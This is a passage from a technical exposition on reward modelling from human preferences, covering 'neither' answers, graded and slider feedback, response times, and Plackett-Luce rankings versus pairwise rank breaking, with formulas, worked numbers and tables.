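The experiment used only simulated labels. A sentiment classifier scored continuations of film reviews, and a positive score counted as acceptable. A program generated 32 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the one the reward model rated highest. It accepted a bad continuation 210 times, compared with 104 when it generated only one per prompt. Generating two batches of 16 and requiring a higher predicted reward cut the 210 to 63. Both procedures used a reward model trained with the outside option, so the improvement shows the value of a stricter threshold, not of collecting "neither" answers.

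A single standard may not be enough if some clips divide opinion more than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that judgments are normally distributed and gives each response both an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine both values, as the paper proves, but they can be calculated from the probabilities of exceeding two different thresholds. Suppose 84 percent of judgments place a response above a threshold of 0 and 50 percent place it above 1. The average must be 1, and the standard deviation must also be 1, because 84 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its average.

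### Why it is better to ask two questions

In the three-way model, an evaluator who answers "neither" cannot also state a preference. Of a hundred people shown C and D, 63 would answer "neither" and only 37 would record a preference, though many of the 63 would have noticed that toppling was worse than shuffling.

*The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) studies a remedy for the same problem in consumer surveys. In a dual-response design, people first choose the best product and then choose again with the no-choice option available. For trajectories, the evaluator would say which clip is better and then whether that clip is acceptable.

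The first answer has the usual Bradley-Terry probability, σ(1.8) = 0.86 for C over D. If the evaluator keeps the same impression of the clips for the second question, the probability of preferring C but rejecting it is 0.86 × 0.63 = 0.54. We can multiply the two probabilities because, under the softmax rule, which clip is preferred is independent of whether either is good enough. All hundred people now give a comparison, and the share who reject both clips is still 63 percent.

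Another weakness of the three-way question is that the softmax rule assumes the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) uses the standard counterexample, in which a traveler who can already take a red bus is offered a blue one that is otherwise identical. Similarly, the model predicts that an evaluator will reject clip B 62 percent of the time when it is shown alone, but will reject both clips only 45 percent of the time when shown two copies of B, although the second copy gives them nothing better to accept. Two clips of the same agent often look nearly alike, so this error could be common. Asking about one clip at a time avoids the error, and the probability that the clip is acceptable is then σ(R − u₀).

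In two consumer studies, Brazell and colleagues found little systematic violation of independence when they added or removed the no-choice option. This supports using the first answers as ordinary comparisons, but the studies did not test near-identical options. They also found that people chose "none" more because the products were unattractive than because the decision was difficult. If evaluators of trajectories behave similarly, a both-bad answer is evidence of low returns.

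Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, report that their model of the two-step format estimated preferences 30 percent more efficiently than a standard model of the one-step format. They measured efficiency by Fisher information, which describes how precisely the answers determine the unknown quantities. However, people considered their budget only in the second question, so the two answers were based on different criteria.

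Similarly, an evaluator might choose the faster of two robots and then reject it for passing too close to a person. A single return with a threshold would not fit both answers, so the reward model would need a separate output for acceptability.

### When the standard moves

Early in training, almost every pair may be bad. A three-way question then produces mostly "neither" answers, which push all the returns down but give the agent little indication of what to do differently. Rho and Lee treat a very high share of rejections as a sign that the system producing the responses needs improvement, for instance by training it on good examples, and suggest that an ordinary comparison may be enough when rejections are very rare. The two-step question is more useful early in training because it still records which trajectory was better, such as a stumble rather than a fall, although the second answer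 is nearly always "no" and adds little.

A harder problem is that people's standards may rise as the agent improves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, comparing language models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when voters cast most of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

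The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests a gradual change rather than a reaction to the last model seen. The data cannot show whether voters raised their threshold or noticed more flaws. An evaluator who watches one robot improve over a few days could also become harsher more quickly or more slowly than these chatbot users did.

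If u₀ rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the probability of "neither" for A and B would rise from 0.31 to 0.55. A reward model that kept u₀ fixed and learned from the later answers would rate both clips a full unit lower. If the standard rose as fast as the agent improved, the acceptability answers would show no progress. Something close to this happened on Arena, where the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4 to 20.6 percent between May 2023 and August 2024, even though an average model from the later month would be expected to score 78 percent against one from the earlier month.

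Repeating some fixed items among the questions is one way to correct for the drift. On Arena, adjusting for monthly changes estimated from other models' pairs reduced the average upward trend on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For trajectories, a designer could show the same few clips in every session and use the answers to estimate a separate u₀ for each session. A designer tracking the agent's progress needs to remove all of the drift to keep the standard fixed, but one deciding whether to release the robot may want to keep it in order to know what people find acceptable now.

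## How is a stated strength of preference modelled, and does it measure a difference in reward?

With buttons for "slightly better" and "much better", an evaluator could record the strength of a preference, which a binary answer omits. For example, they could mark the striding robot in clip A as much better than the toppling robot in clip D but only slightly better than the shuffling robot in clip B. To train on such answers, a designer has to decide what each grade means. It could mean a range of reward gaps, the probability that the preferred clip is better, or a minimum reward gap. Each interpretation leads to a different training loss.

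### Cutting a noisy gap into grades

In 1992 Alan Agresti showed how to extend models of paired comparison to graded answers. In one of his models, as in Rao and Kupper's, the evaluator perceives the true gap Δ plus logistic noise. Fixed thresholds divide the range of perceived gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and the evaluator reports the grade whose interval contains the gap they perceived. The thresholds are symmetric around zero, because swapping the two clips should reverse the preference without changing its strength.

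A single threshold at zero gives two grades and the Bradley-Terry model. Two thresholds, at −δ and δ, give three grades and Rao and Kupper's model of ties. Four grades need three thresholds, at −τ, 0 and τ:

P(clip 1 much better) = σ(Δ − τ)

P(clip 1 slightly better) = σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − τ)

P(clip 2 slightly better) = σ(Δ + τ) − σ(Δ)

P(clip 2 much better) = 1 − σ(Δ + τ)

The gap for A against B is 1.0. If τ = 2, the probability of "A much better" is σ(−1), or 0.27, and the probability of "A slightly better" is σ(1) − σ(−1), or 0.46. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table.

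| Comparison | Gap Δ | First much better | First slightly better | Second slightly better | Second much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The probabilities of the two answers that favor A over B add up to 0.73, the Bradley-Terry probability. A designer who stops trusting the grades can therefore keep only the record of which trajectory won and still have ordinary binary data.

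τ is estimated from the evaluators' answers, and training can adjust it along with the reward model. Pairs of nearly equal clips are especially useful for estimating it. With τ = 2, evaluators would call one of two equal clips "much better" 24 percent of the time. If they did so only 5 percent of the time, τ would be about 3.7.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer given. For "A slightly better", its slope with respect to the predicted gap Δ̂ is σ(Δ̂) + σ(Δ̂ − τ) − 1, which is zero when Δ̂ is halfway between the two thresholds, at 1.0. Training on this answer therefore raises a predicted gap below 1.0 and lowers one above it, whereas a single binary answer always widens the gap in favour of the preferred trajectory, however large it already is. "A much better" also widens the gap without limit, but its slope is steeper than a binary answer's. At a predicted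 gap of zero, the slope has size 0.88, compared with 0.5 under Bradley-Terry.

### Two shortcuts: soft labels and margins

Many projects keep the Bradley-Terry loss and modify it to account for the grade. One modification is a soft label, which replaces the usual μ = 1 for the winning clip with a fraction. If "slightly better" becomes μ = 0.75, the slope of the loss is σ(Δ̂) − 0.75, so training moves the predicted gap Δ̂ towards log 3, or about 1.1. The designer has in effect assumed that three in four evaluators would choose a clip rated "slightly better".

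The other modification is a margin. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language models used the loss

loss = −log σ(Δ̂ − m)

where m is larger when the annotator stated a stronger preference. The report tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four grades, and a second set three times as large. The larger margins improved accuracy on clearly different responses but reduced it on similar ones.

For the top grade, a margin of τ gives exactly the same loss as the ordinal likelihood. The two differ on "slightly better". A margin treats a grade as a lower bound on the predicted gap, so it still pushes the gap upwards however large it already is, and "slightly better" never counts as evidence that the gap is small.

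Suppose people answer according to the four-grade model with τ = 2, and the reward model is trained on an unlimited number of answers for each pair. The next table shows the gaps it would learn from soft labels of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and from margins of 2 for "much better" and 0 for "slightly better".

| Comparison | True gap | Learned from soft labels | Learned with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
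| A against B | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.65 |
| A against D | 3.0 | 2.28 | 4.72 |

Soft labels shrink all three gaps by about a quarter, and margins widen them by a little more than half. Each method nearly preserves their relative sizes, so an agent trained on either set of rewards would probably behave much like one trained on the true rewards. So if all evaluators share the same thresholds, the choice of loss matters less than you would expect from the formulas.

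*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for soft labels. It assumes "marginal unbiasedness", meaning that people's numerical labels for a pair average to the true probability that the first item is better. As in the wisdom of the crowd, individual labels may be wrong as long as the errors cancel. Binary answers satisfy this assumption automatically, because if 73 percent of evaluators choose A over B, labels of 1 for A and 0 for B average 0.73.

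Under this assumption, finer labels are less noisy. Binary labels for A against B have a standard deviation of 0.44. An evaluator with five levels could give the same average by answering 0.75 92% of the time and 0.5 the other 8%, which has a standard deviation of 0.07. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* compared exact "oracle" labels with five-level, three-level and binary ones, and found that finer labels produced more accurate reward models, both on data similar to the training data and on other data.

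People's grades may not average out in this way. If they answer by thresholds, with τ = 2, the soft labels for A against B average 0.67 instead of 0.73. The only fixed values that would then satisfy the assumption for every gap are 1 for both grades in favor of a clip and 0 for both grades against it, which discards the strength. The assumption is easier to defend when a label is a share of votes than when it is a number a designer has assigned to the words "slightly better".

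### A grade that does not depend on the gap

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied soft labels to trajectories. Their interface accepts any number from 0 to 1 as the strength of preference between two segments, and the cross-entropy loss uses this number directly. On simulated walking and running tasks, they report higher total rewards than with a fixed choice of left, right or equal. They also trained a regression model on the early answers to predict later ones, which reduced the number of answers needed by up to 30 percent without a significant loss of reward.

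The evaluator in their method section is a program, and its grade does not measure the difference between the segments. The program finds the winner, rescales the winner's reward so that the 10th percentile of all collected rewards becomes 0 and the 90th becomes 1, and computes

label = 0.5 + 0.5 × (rescaled reward of the winner)

The loser's reward helps determine which trajectory wins but doesn't otherwise affect the label. Suppose the two percentiles are at −1 and 2. B then beats C with a label of 0.83, and C beats D with a label of 0.80, although the reward gap between C and D is nine times the gap between B and C. A beats both B and D with a label of 1.

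Two poor segments always receive a label near 0.5, so the label partly records whether the better segment is good, which a true measure of the gap in reward would not. This extra information may help an agent learn, as a "both bad" answer might, but the reported gains are not evidence that strength of preference helps.

### How a slider turns a gap into a position

A slider lets people express many grades of preference without a label for each. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two robot trajectories with a slider between them. The ends mean a strong preference for the first trajectory (ψ = 1) or the second (ψ = −1), and the middle means no preference. Their model of the answer has three parts.

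The first is saturation. Let δ* be the largest reward gap between any two trajectories available. A user with saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, moves the slider all the way to one end whenever the gap is at least α·δ*. For smaller gaps the position is proportional to the gap:

ψ = Δ / (α·δ*)

Among the four walking clips, the largest gap is 3.0, between A and D. For A against B, a user with α = 1 would place the slider at 0.33 and a user with α = 0.5 would place it at 0.67. Because α isn't known in advance, the program estimates it together with the reward.

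The model then adds normally distributed noise to the position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the main simulations, and rounds the result to the nearest step on the slider. A step size of 0.1 gives 21 positions. A step size of 1 leaves only −1, 0 and 1, which is a choice with an "about equal" option.

The slider model is close to an ordinal likelihood with evenly spaced thresholds and normal instead of logistic noise. One difference is that mistakes become vanishingly rare in Agresti's model as the gap grows, whereas the slider model gives the same distribution of answers for any gap beyond saturation, so some noise remains however obvious the comparison is.

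Wilde and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height, with unknown weights. Without noise, a binary choice rules out every set of weights that gives the other trajectory a higher reward. A slider position short of the end gives an equation for the weights, because it also specifies the size of the difference in reward relative to the user's scale. The weights consistent with the slider answers are always a subset of those consistent with the corresponding choices. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, for the same questions and without noise, the worst possible error is never larger with the slider than with the binary choice.

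### What the slider gained in simulation

The main simulation used a driving task with ten features. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 random sets of weights and combined each with four values of α, which gave 284 runs per method. They compared the slider with the three-answer version by measuring alignment, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two are proportional and near 0 for a random guess.

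After 20 questions chosen to give the most information, the slider raised alignment from 0.77 to 0.86 according to the paper's main text, or from 0.79 to 0.90 according to its appendix. The slider also did better with random questions and with questions chosen to expose the worst possible mistakes.

Results in the appendix suggest that the slider roughly halved the number of questions needed to reach similar alignment. With informative questions, alignment reached 0.81 after ten slider answers and 0.79 after twenty three-way answers. The pattern was the same for the other two ways of choosing questions.

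The gain in the robot's behavior was smaller. With the three-way choice, the trajectory that the learned weights ranked best already earned 97 percent of the maximum reward after 20 informative questions, so the slider could add at most three percentage points. The simulated users answered according to the model that the program assumed. When the noise was three times as large, all methods did worse, but the slider kept its advantage in alignment and reward.

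### What people did with the slider

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies in which people taught a mobile robot to serve a drink. The robot could vary its speed, the height of its path, the drink it served, the position of a pan, and whether it moved the drink over the pan or behind it. To encourage consistent answers, participants first wrote down their preferences for each of these. They then answered ten questions in each condition, as well as ten randomly chosen slider questions for validation.

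The first study, with 18 participants, compared the slider with three-way choices on random questions and also tested the slider with informative questions. The second, with 14 participants, compared the two formats on informative questions only.

| Study and condition | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Rating of resulting trajectory (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| First: three-way choice, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
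| First: slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First: slider, informative questions | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second: three-way choice, informative questions | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Second: slider, informative questions | −28.8 | 4.5 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means better prediction. The slider's advantage in prediction was statistically significant in both studies, but its effect on the ratings was not. With random questions, people gave slightly lower ratings to the trajectories learned from slider answers. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in such a simple task, and that the slider mainly improved predictions about worse trajectories.

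The validation answers were also given on a slider, which could favor the slider condition. People may have habits in using a slider that only a model trained on slider answers can learn. Wilde and colleagues checked this with data from the first study by training on the first seven answers in each condition and testing on three slider answers and three choices. Training on slider answers still gave significantly better predictions, with either random or informative questions. The validation format is therefore unlikely to explain the result entirely, though half of the smaller test still used slider answers and the check did not cover the second study.

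Part of the slider's advantage may have come from learning how far each person tends to move it. If the scores use natural logarithms, guessing uniformly among the 21 slider positions would score −30.4 for ten answers. The slider-trained models did slightly better than this with informative questions but worse with random ones. The choice-trained models did much worse in both studies, presumably because they confidently predicted the wrong positions.

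Doing much better would have been hard because people's answers varied so much. In a pilot with three participants, a noise level of 0.35 fitted best, 3.5 times the level in the main simulations. With that much noise and α = 1, a user comparing A with B would place the slider on B's side about 14 percent of the time. Even a model using the user's true reward would score only about −27 on ten answers away from the ends of the slider.

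Participants also found the slider harder to use than the three-way choice. On a five-point scale for ease, they rated it 3.8 in the first study and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three-way choice. The slider was meant to be more expressive, but they didn't find it significantly so.

### One person's "much better" is another's "slightly better"

All these models assume that a grade reflects the reward gap in the same way every time. The most obvious problem is that people use scales differently. Suppose one evaluator has a threshold of τ = 1 for "much better" and another has τ = 3. When they compare A with B, the first says "A much better" half the time and the second only 12 percent of the time, although both perceive the same gap with the same noise.

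If a designer fits their answers with a single threshold of τ = 2, the model learns a gap of about 1.6 from the first evaluator and 0.7 from the second, although the true gap is 1.0. This does most harm when each evaluator judges different clips, because differences between the evaluators then appear in the learned reward as differences between the clips. If the first evaluator judged the early clips and the second judged the later ones, the agent's early progress would appear much larger than its later progress. Binary answers don't have this problem, because both evaluators choose A over B 73 percent of the time.

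The usual remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each evaluator. With a slider, the program does this by learning the saturation parameter α for each user. With named grades, a designer would fit a separate τ for each person and keep it close to the group's average for anyone who had given only a few answers.

Frequent use of "much better" can also mean that an evaluator saw pairs with larger gaps. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs to have evaluators judge some of the same pairs or assign pairs at random. Evaluators may also differ in choice consistency, β, which affects how predictably they grade a given pair, so the model may need both a threshold and a β for each person.

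An evaluator's thresholds may also change over time. If an agent's early clips include falls and its later clips differ only in smoothness, the evaluator may start to label as "much better" a difference they would have called "slight" an hour earlier. The slider model defines a strong preference relative to the largest gap among all available trajectories, but a user who has watched only six of them doesn't know how large that gap is. Repeating a few pairs in every session would show whether the evaluator's grading had changed.

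### Size or confidence?

A harder problem is that people may report how sure they are instead of how large the difference is. If two clips are identical except that the robot scuffs its foot in one, an evaluator can be certain that the other is better and still think the difference is trivial. If one robot is much faster and the other much safer, the evaluator may think the choice is important but be unsure which to prefer.

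The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this distinction, because a larger reward gap always makes the choice more predictable. With a constant β, an evaluator's near-certainty implies a large gap. If the grades record confidence, a soft-label loss is more natural, since it treats a grade as a probability. But the inferred gap will then be too large for the scuffed foot and too small for the choice between speed and safety.

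Differences in reward should add up, so a designer can test whether slider positions measure them. If A's return is 1.0 above B's, and B's is 2.0 above D's, then A's must be 3.0 above D's. If the user reports these differences on a slider with α = 1, the positions would average 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0. If the user instead reports confidence, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty, the positions would be 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, and the first two add up to far more than the third. A designer could run this check on a few dozen sets of three clips, preferably with gaps in return small enough to keep the answers away from the ends of the slider.

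### Asking which comparison is easier

A designer can avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare two differences instead of grading one. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "distinguishability query" that shows the evaluator two pairs of trajectories. The evaluator says which pair is easier to tell apart and then gives a preference for that pair only.

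Shown A with D and B with C, an evaluator would probably say that A and D are easier and that A is better. If "easier" means a larger gap, the answer implies that

R_A − R_D > |R_B − R_C|

A binary answer on the first pair would show only that R_A > R_D. The evaluator never has to say whether B or C is better, which they would get wrong 45% of the time.

This format doesn't depend on what an evaluator means by "much better". An evaluator with τ = 1 and one with τ = 3 would give the same answer about which gap is larger. Enough comparisons of this kind can also determine the rewards precisely, up to their zero point and unit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, an ordering of differences fixes a utility function to this extent.

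Feng and colleagues also developed a method for choosing questions that balances how informative they are against how easy they are. They report faster learning and easier questions on simulated control tasks, with the most promising results in classical control problems. However, the evaluator must watch four clips instead of two. The format also doesn't solve the problem of confidence. Two clips that differ only by a scuffed foot are very easy to compare, so if people judge ease by how certain they are, training will still overestimate the difference in reward between the clips.

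### Using strength that people reveal without stating it

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues use this in ResponseRank, a method that learns from the order of response times without assuming an exact relation between time and reward. It divides the comparisons into groups, or strata, within which the times should be comparable, such as one per evaluator, and ranks the comparisons in each stratum from fastest to slowest.

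Suppose one evaluator chooses A over D in 1.2 seconds, A over B in 1.9 and B over C in 3.4. ResponseRank places the three comparisons in that order and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero at the end. The score of each comparison is the predicted gap between winner and loser. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of the ranking as a series of softmax choices, each from the items that remain. With the true gaps of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the probability is

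[exp(3.0) / (exp(3.0) + exp(1.0) + exp(0.2) + 1)] × [exp(1.0) / (exp(1.0) + exp(0.2) + 1)] × [exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + 1)]

or 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.24. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings more probable. The item at zero is there to record who won, since a comparison with a negative predicted gap would rank below it. If a stratum contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), so answers without a usable response time can still contribute as ordinary Bradley-Terry data.

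Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices with known rewards, in 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each. They divided the comparisons among five strata and multiplied the response times in each stratum by a different random factor, to simulate some evaluators being much slower than others. In the first version, the choices and times had no noise. In the second, the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and the times were noisy. The third used a drift-diffusion model, a psychological theory in which a person accumulates evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly.

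| Simulated answers | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, one stratum for everyone | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 67.2 |

ResponseRank also estimated the sizes of the gaps better. The correlation between the true and predicted sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.67 without noise, and from 0.50 to 0.56 under the drift-diffusion model. ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley-Terry training.

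Putting everyone in one stratum made the predictions worse than ignoring response times. Pooling grades from people with different thresholds carries a similar risk. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed the differences in speed between people, a regression that assumed the correct formula relating time to gap recovered the gaps slightly better than ResponseRank in the noise-free version. With those differences, the same regression predicted only 64 percent of choices correctly. Assuming an exact scale therefore helps if people share it but does harm if they don't.

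Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on human answers. The test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four people judging each pair. The workers also had to grade their preferences and explain them, which may have hidden any relation between response time and strength of preference.

MultiPref also records whether each preference was "slight" or "clear", which allows a direct test of stated strength. Ranking each worker's clear preferences above their slight ones gave a score 0.6 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two grades, many comparisons had the same label and could not be ranked against each other, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from finer grades.

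Agreement among the four workers was a much better signal. Ranking the comparisons by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, and the saving in pairs does not account for the extra judgments.

For trajectories, Kaufmann and colleagues measured strength of preference by the exact difference in simulated return, which is better information than a person could provide. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks and a highway-merging task, with 5,000 comparisons and five runs for each configuration. With this information, the reward models were generally more accurate and the agents performed somewhat better, but the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

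## How does the Plackett-Luce model use a best-of-K choice or a ranking?

A best-of-K choice or a ranking covers more clips than a grade, which adds detail about only two. Neither a choice nor a ranking depends on what people mean by "much better". The Plackett-Luce model is the usual model for both.

### Choose the best, remove it, choose again

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. To derive the softmax rule from this property, let vᵢ be the odds of choosing clip i over a reference clip, D. If these odds are the same in every set of clips, the probability of choosing clip i must be vᵢ divided by the sum of the v's in the set. Setting Rᵢ = log vᵢ gives the softmax rule.

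An evaluator who follows the rule and sees all four walking clips picks A as the best with probability 0.58, B with 0.21, C with 0.18 and D with 0.03. The odds of picking A over B are 2.7 to 1, the same as when the evaluator sees only those two.

In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett extended the rule to rankings. The evaluator chooses the best clip, sets it aside, chooses the best of the rest, and continues until one clip is left. If R₍ₖ₎ is the return of the clip in kth place, the probability of the whole ranking is

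P(ranking) = product over k = 1 to K − 1 of exp(R₍ₖ₎) / [sum over j = k to K of exp(R₍ⱼ₎)]

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the choices are as follows.

| Clips available | Clip chosen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 0.582 |
| B, C, D | B | 0.512 |
| C, D | C | 0.858 |

The product is 0.26. An evaluator who ordered the clips at random would give this ranking with probability 1/24, or 0.04.

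Taking the negative logarithm gives the training loss, with hats for predicted returns:

loss = sum over k = 1 to m of {log[sum over j = k to K of exp(R̂₍ⱼ₎)] − R̂₍ₖ₎}

For a full ranking, m = K − 1. If the evaluator orders only the best m clips, the sum stops at m, but the other clips still appear inside the logarithms. A best-of-K choice keeps only the first term. At the true returns, the loss is 0.54 for choosing A as the best, 1.21 for placing A first and B second, and 1.36 for the full ranking.

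Suppose an untrained network gives all four clips the same return. The answer "A is best" raises A's return with a slope of 0.75 and lowers each of the others with a slope of 0.25, so B, C and D stay equal. The full ranking A > B > C > D also separates B, C and D, because it raises A with a slope of 0.75 and B with a slope of 0.42, and lowers C with a slope of 0.08 and D with a slope of 1.08.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

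Many projects convert a ranking into pairwise comparisons and train on those with the Bradley-Terry loss, a method called rank breaking. A ranking of K clips gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives six. OpenAI trained the reward model for its InstructGPT language models this way, on rankings of several responses to the same prompt (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

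A ranking of four trajectories implies six pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. A ranking therefore has only 24 possible orders, whereas six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) describes the Plackett-Luce model in another way, which makes the dependence between pairs easier to see. The evaluator forms one impression of each clip, equal to its return plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and sorts the clips by these impressions. If the noise lowers the impression of A, A is more likely to rank below each of the other three clips. C ranks above A in 23 percent of all rankings, but in 37 percent of those that place B above A.

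Even so, training on the pairs recovers the right returns if the Plackett-Luce model is correct. The probability that one clip ranks above another is then the one Bradley-Terry gives, whichever other clips are in the list. For example, A is above B in 73 percent of rankings and above D in 95 percent. The average slope of each pair's loss is therefore zero at the true gap in returns, and so is the average slope of the summed loss. Dependence between the pairs makes the estimates vary more from one dataset to another, but it does not change the values they converge to as the data grow.

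This argument requires using every pair from every ranking, or a suitable selection of them. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which selections give consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true values as the number of rankings grows. Using all the pairs does, and so does using only the pairs that contain at least one of the top k items, which covers a best-of-K choice split into "A beats B", "A beats C" and "A beats D".

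Using only neighboring pairs in a ranking is not consistent unless all the items are equally good, even though the pairs A over B, B over C and C over D determine the whole order. This is because clips as different as A and D are usually neighbors only when the evaluator has misplaced one of them. In rankings where they are neighbors, A is above D 84 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent across all rankings. Those pairs alone imply a gap of 1.6, when the true gap is 3.0.

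A similar error can occur when evaluators give only part of an order. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), extracting every available pair from partial orderings and weighting them equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose evaluators sort the four clips into the two better and the two worse. A is in the better group in 83 percent of the answers that separate A from C, which implies a gap of 1.6 instead of 1.2. The correct likelihood sums the probabilities of all the orders that fit the answer. The probability that A and B are the better two is the probability of A then B, 0.30, plus that of B then A, 0.16.

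### What splitting costs

Zhu and colleagues compare the two losses for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They show that both recover the true weights, but that the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has smaller variance when there are many rankings.

They do not say how much smaller. For clips with equal returns, the standard formulas for the two variances give a simple ratio:

variance from pairs / variance from full likelihood = [4(K + 1) / 3K] × [(K − H) / (K − 1)]

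where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Splitting raises the variance by 6 percent for rankings of four clips, 10 percent for six and 14 percent for nine. However long the ranking, the increase stays below a third.

In simulations by Azari Soufiani and colleagues with up to 1,000 rankings, a method based on all the pairs estimated the items' strengths about as accurately as maximum likelihood. Their method uses the same pairs as the Bradley-Terry loss but solves a set of linear equations instead of minimizing that loss. Leaving out part of each ranking reduced accuracy more than using pairs instead of maximum likelihood did. With 100 rankings of ten items, the error fell significantly with each additional position included, up to the seventh.

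*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) says that breaking rankings into pairs makes computation much faster but significantly reduces accuracy. Speed mattered in that work because the datasets were large and the rankings took varied forms. It is a weak reason to split rankings of four or six clips, because the network scores each clip once with either the pairwise or the Plackett-Luce loss, and the few extra sums in the Plackett-Luce formula take almost no time.

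Treating the six pairs from a ranking of four as independent makes the error bars too narrow. With equal returns, the pairs are worth only 3.6 independent comparisons, so the true standard errors are about 29 percent larger than the calculated ones. Rankings also get too much weight in a dataset that mixes them with single comparisons. A ranking of six, for example, contributes 15 pairs to the loss but is worth about 6.4 single comparisons.

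### Near-identical clips

Splitting looks like a small mistake so far, but the comparison changes when the Plackett-Luce model is wrong. The model's assumption most likely to fail is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which also caused trouble for the "neither" button.

Suppose an evaluator sees three near-identical clips of the robot striding, each with A's return, and one clip of it shuffling, with B's return. Someone who misjudges one striding clip will misjudge the other two in the same way, so the choice is effectively between striding and shuffling. The evaluator chooses striding 73 percent of the time, as in a direct comparison. Those choices are split among three clips, which get 24 percent each, while the shuffling clip gets 27 percent. A reward model trained on these best-of-four choices would score shuffling slightly above striding.

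Copies of a clip affect full rankings too. Suppose the evaluator always keeps the copies together, in random order, and ranks them above or below the remaining clip with the Bradley-Terry probability. The table shows the gap between A and B that each method would learn from unlimited data if the true gap is 1.0.

| Training data and loss | Three copies of A, one B | One A, three copies of B |
|---|---|---|
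| Best-of-four choices, softmax loss | −0.10 | 2.10 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce loss | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| Full rankings split into pairs, Bradley-Terry loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the right answer because the copies of A rank above B 73 percent of the time, whatever else is in the list. Accepting 6 percent more variance is sensible here because it avoids a much larger error. A best-of-four choice can't be split this way, since the evaluator never compares the shuffling clip with the striding clips that were not chosen. The designer can only avoid showing near-copies together, for example by drawing the clips from different stages of training.

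Real sets of clips will rarely be this extreme, but there is evidence that human rankings depart from the model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The all-pairs method and maximum likelihood had approached the same answer on simulated data, but they did not on the sushi rankings. The researchers attributed this mainly to a poor fit of the Plackett-Luce model. Because the researchers defined the true values as the maximum-likelihood estimates from the whole dataset, the results cannot show which method was closer to people's actual preferences.

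Some work on agents assumes independence. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) does so to ensure that rankings within small batches of trajectories agree with a single overall order. The assumption is safer there because a program ranks the trajectories by their returns, so near-copies cannot split the vote.

### The worst clip and the lower ranks

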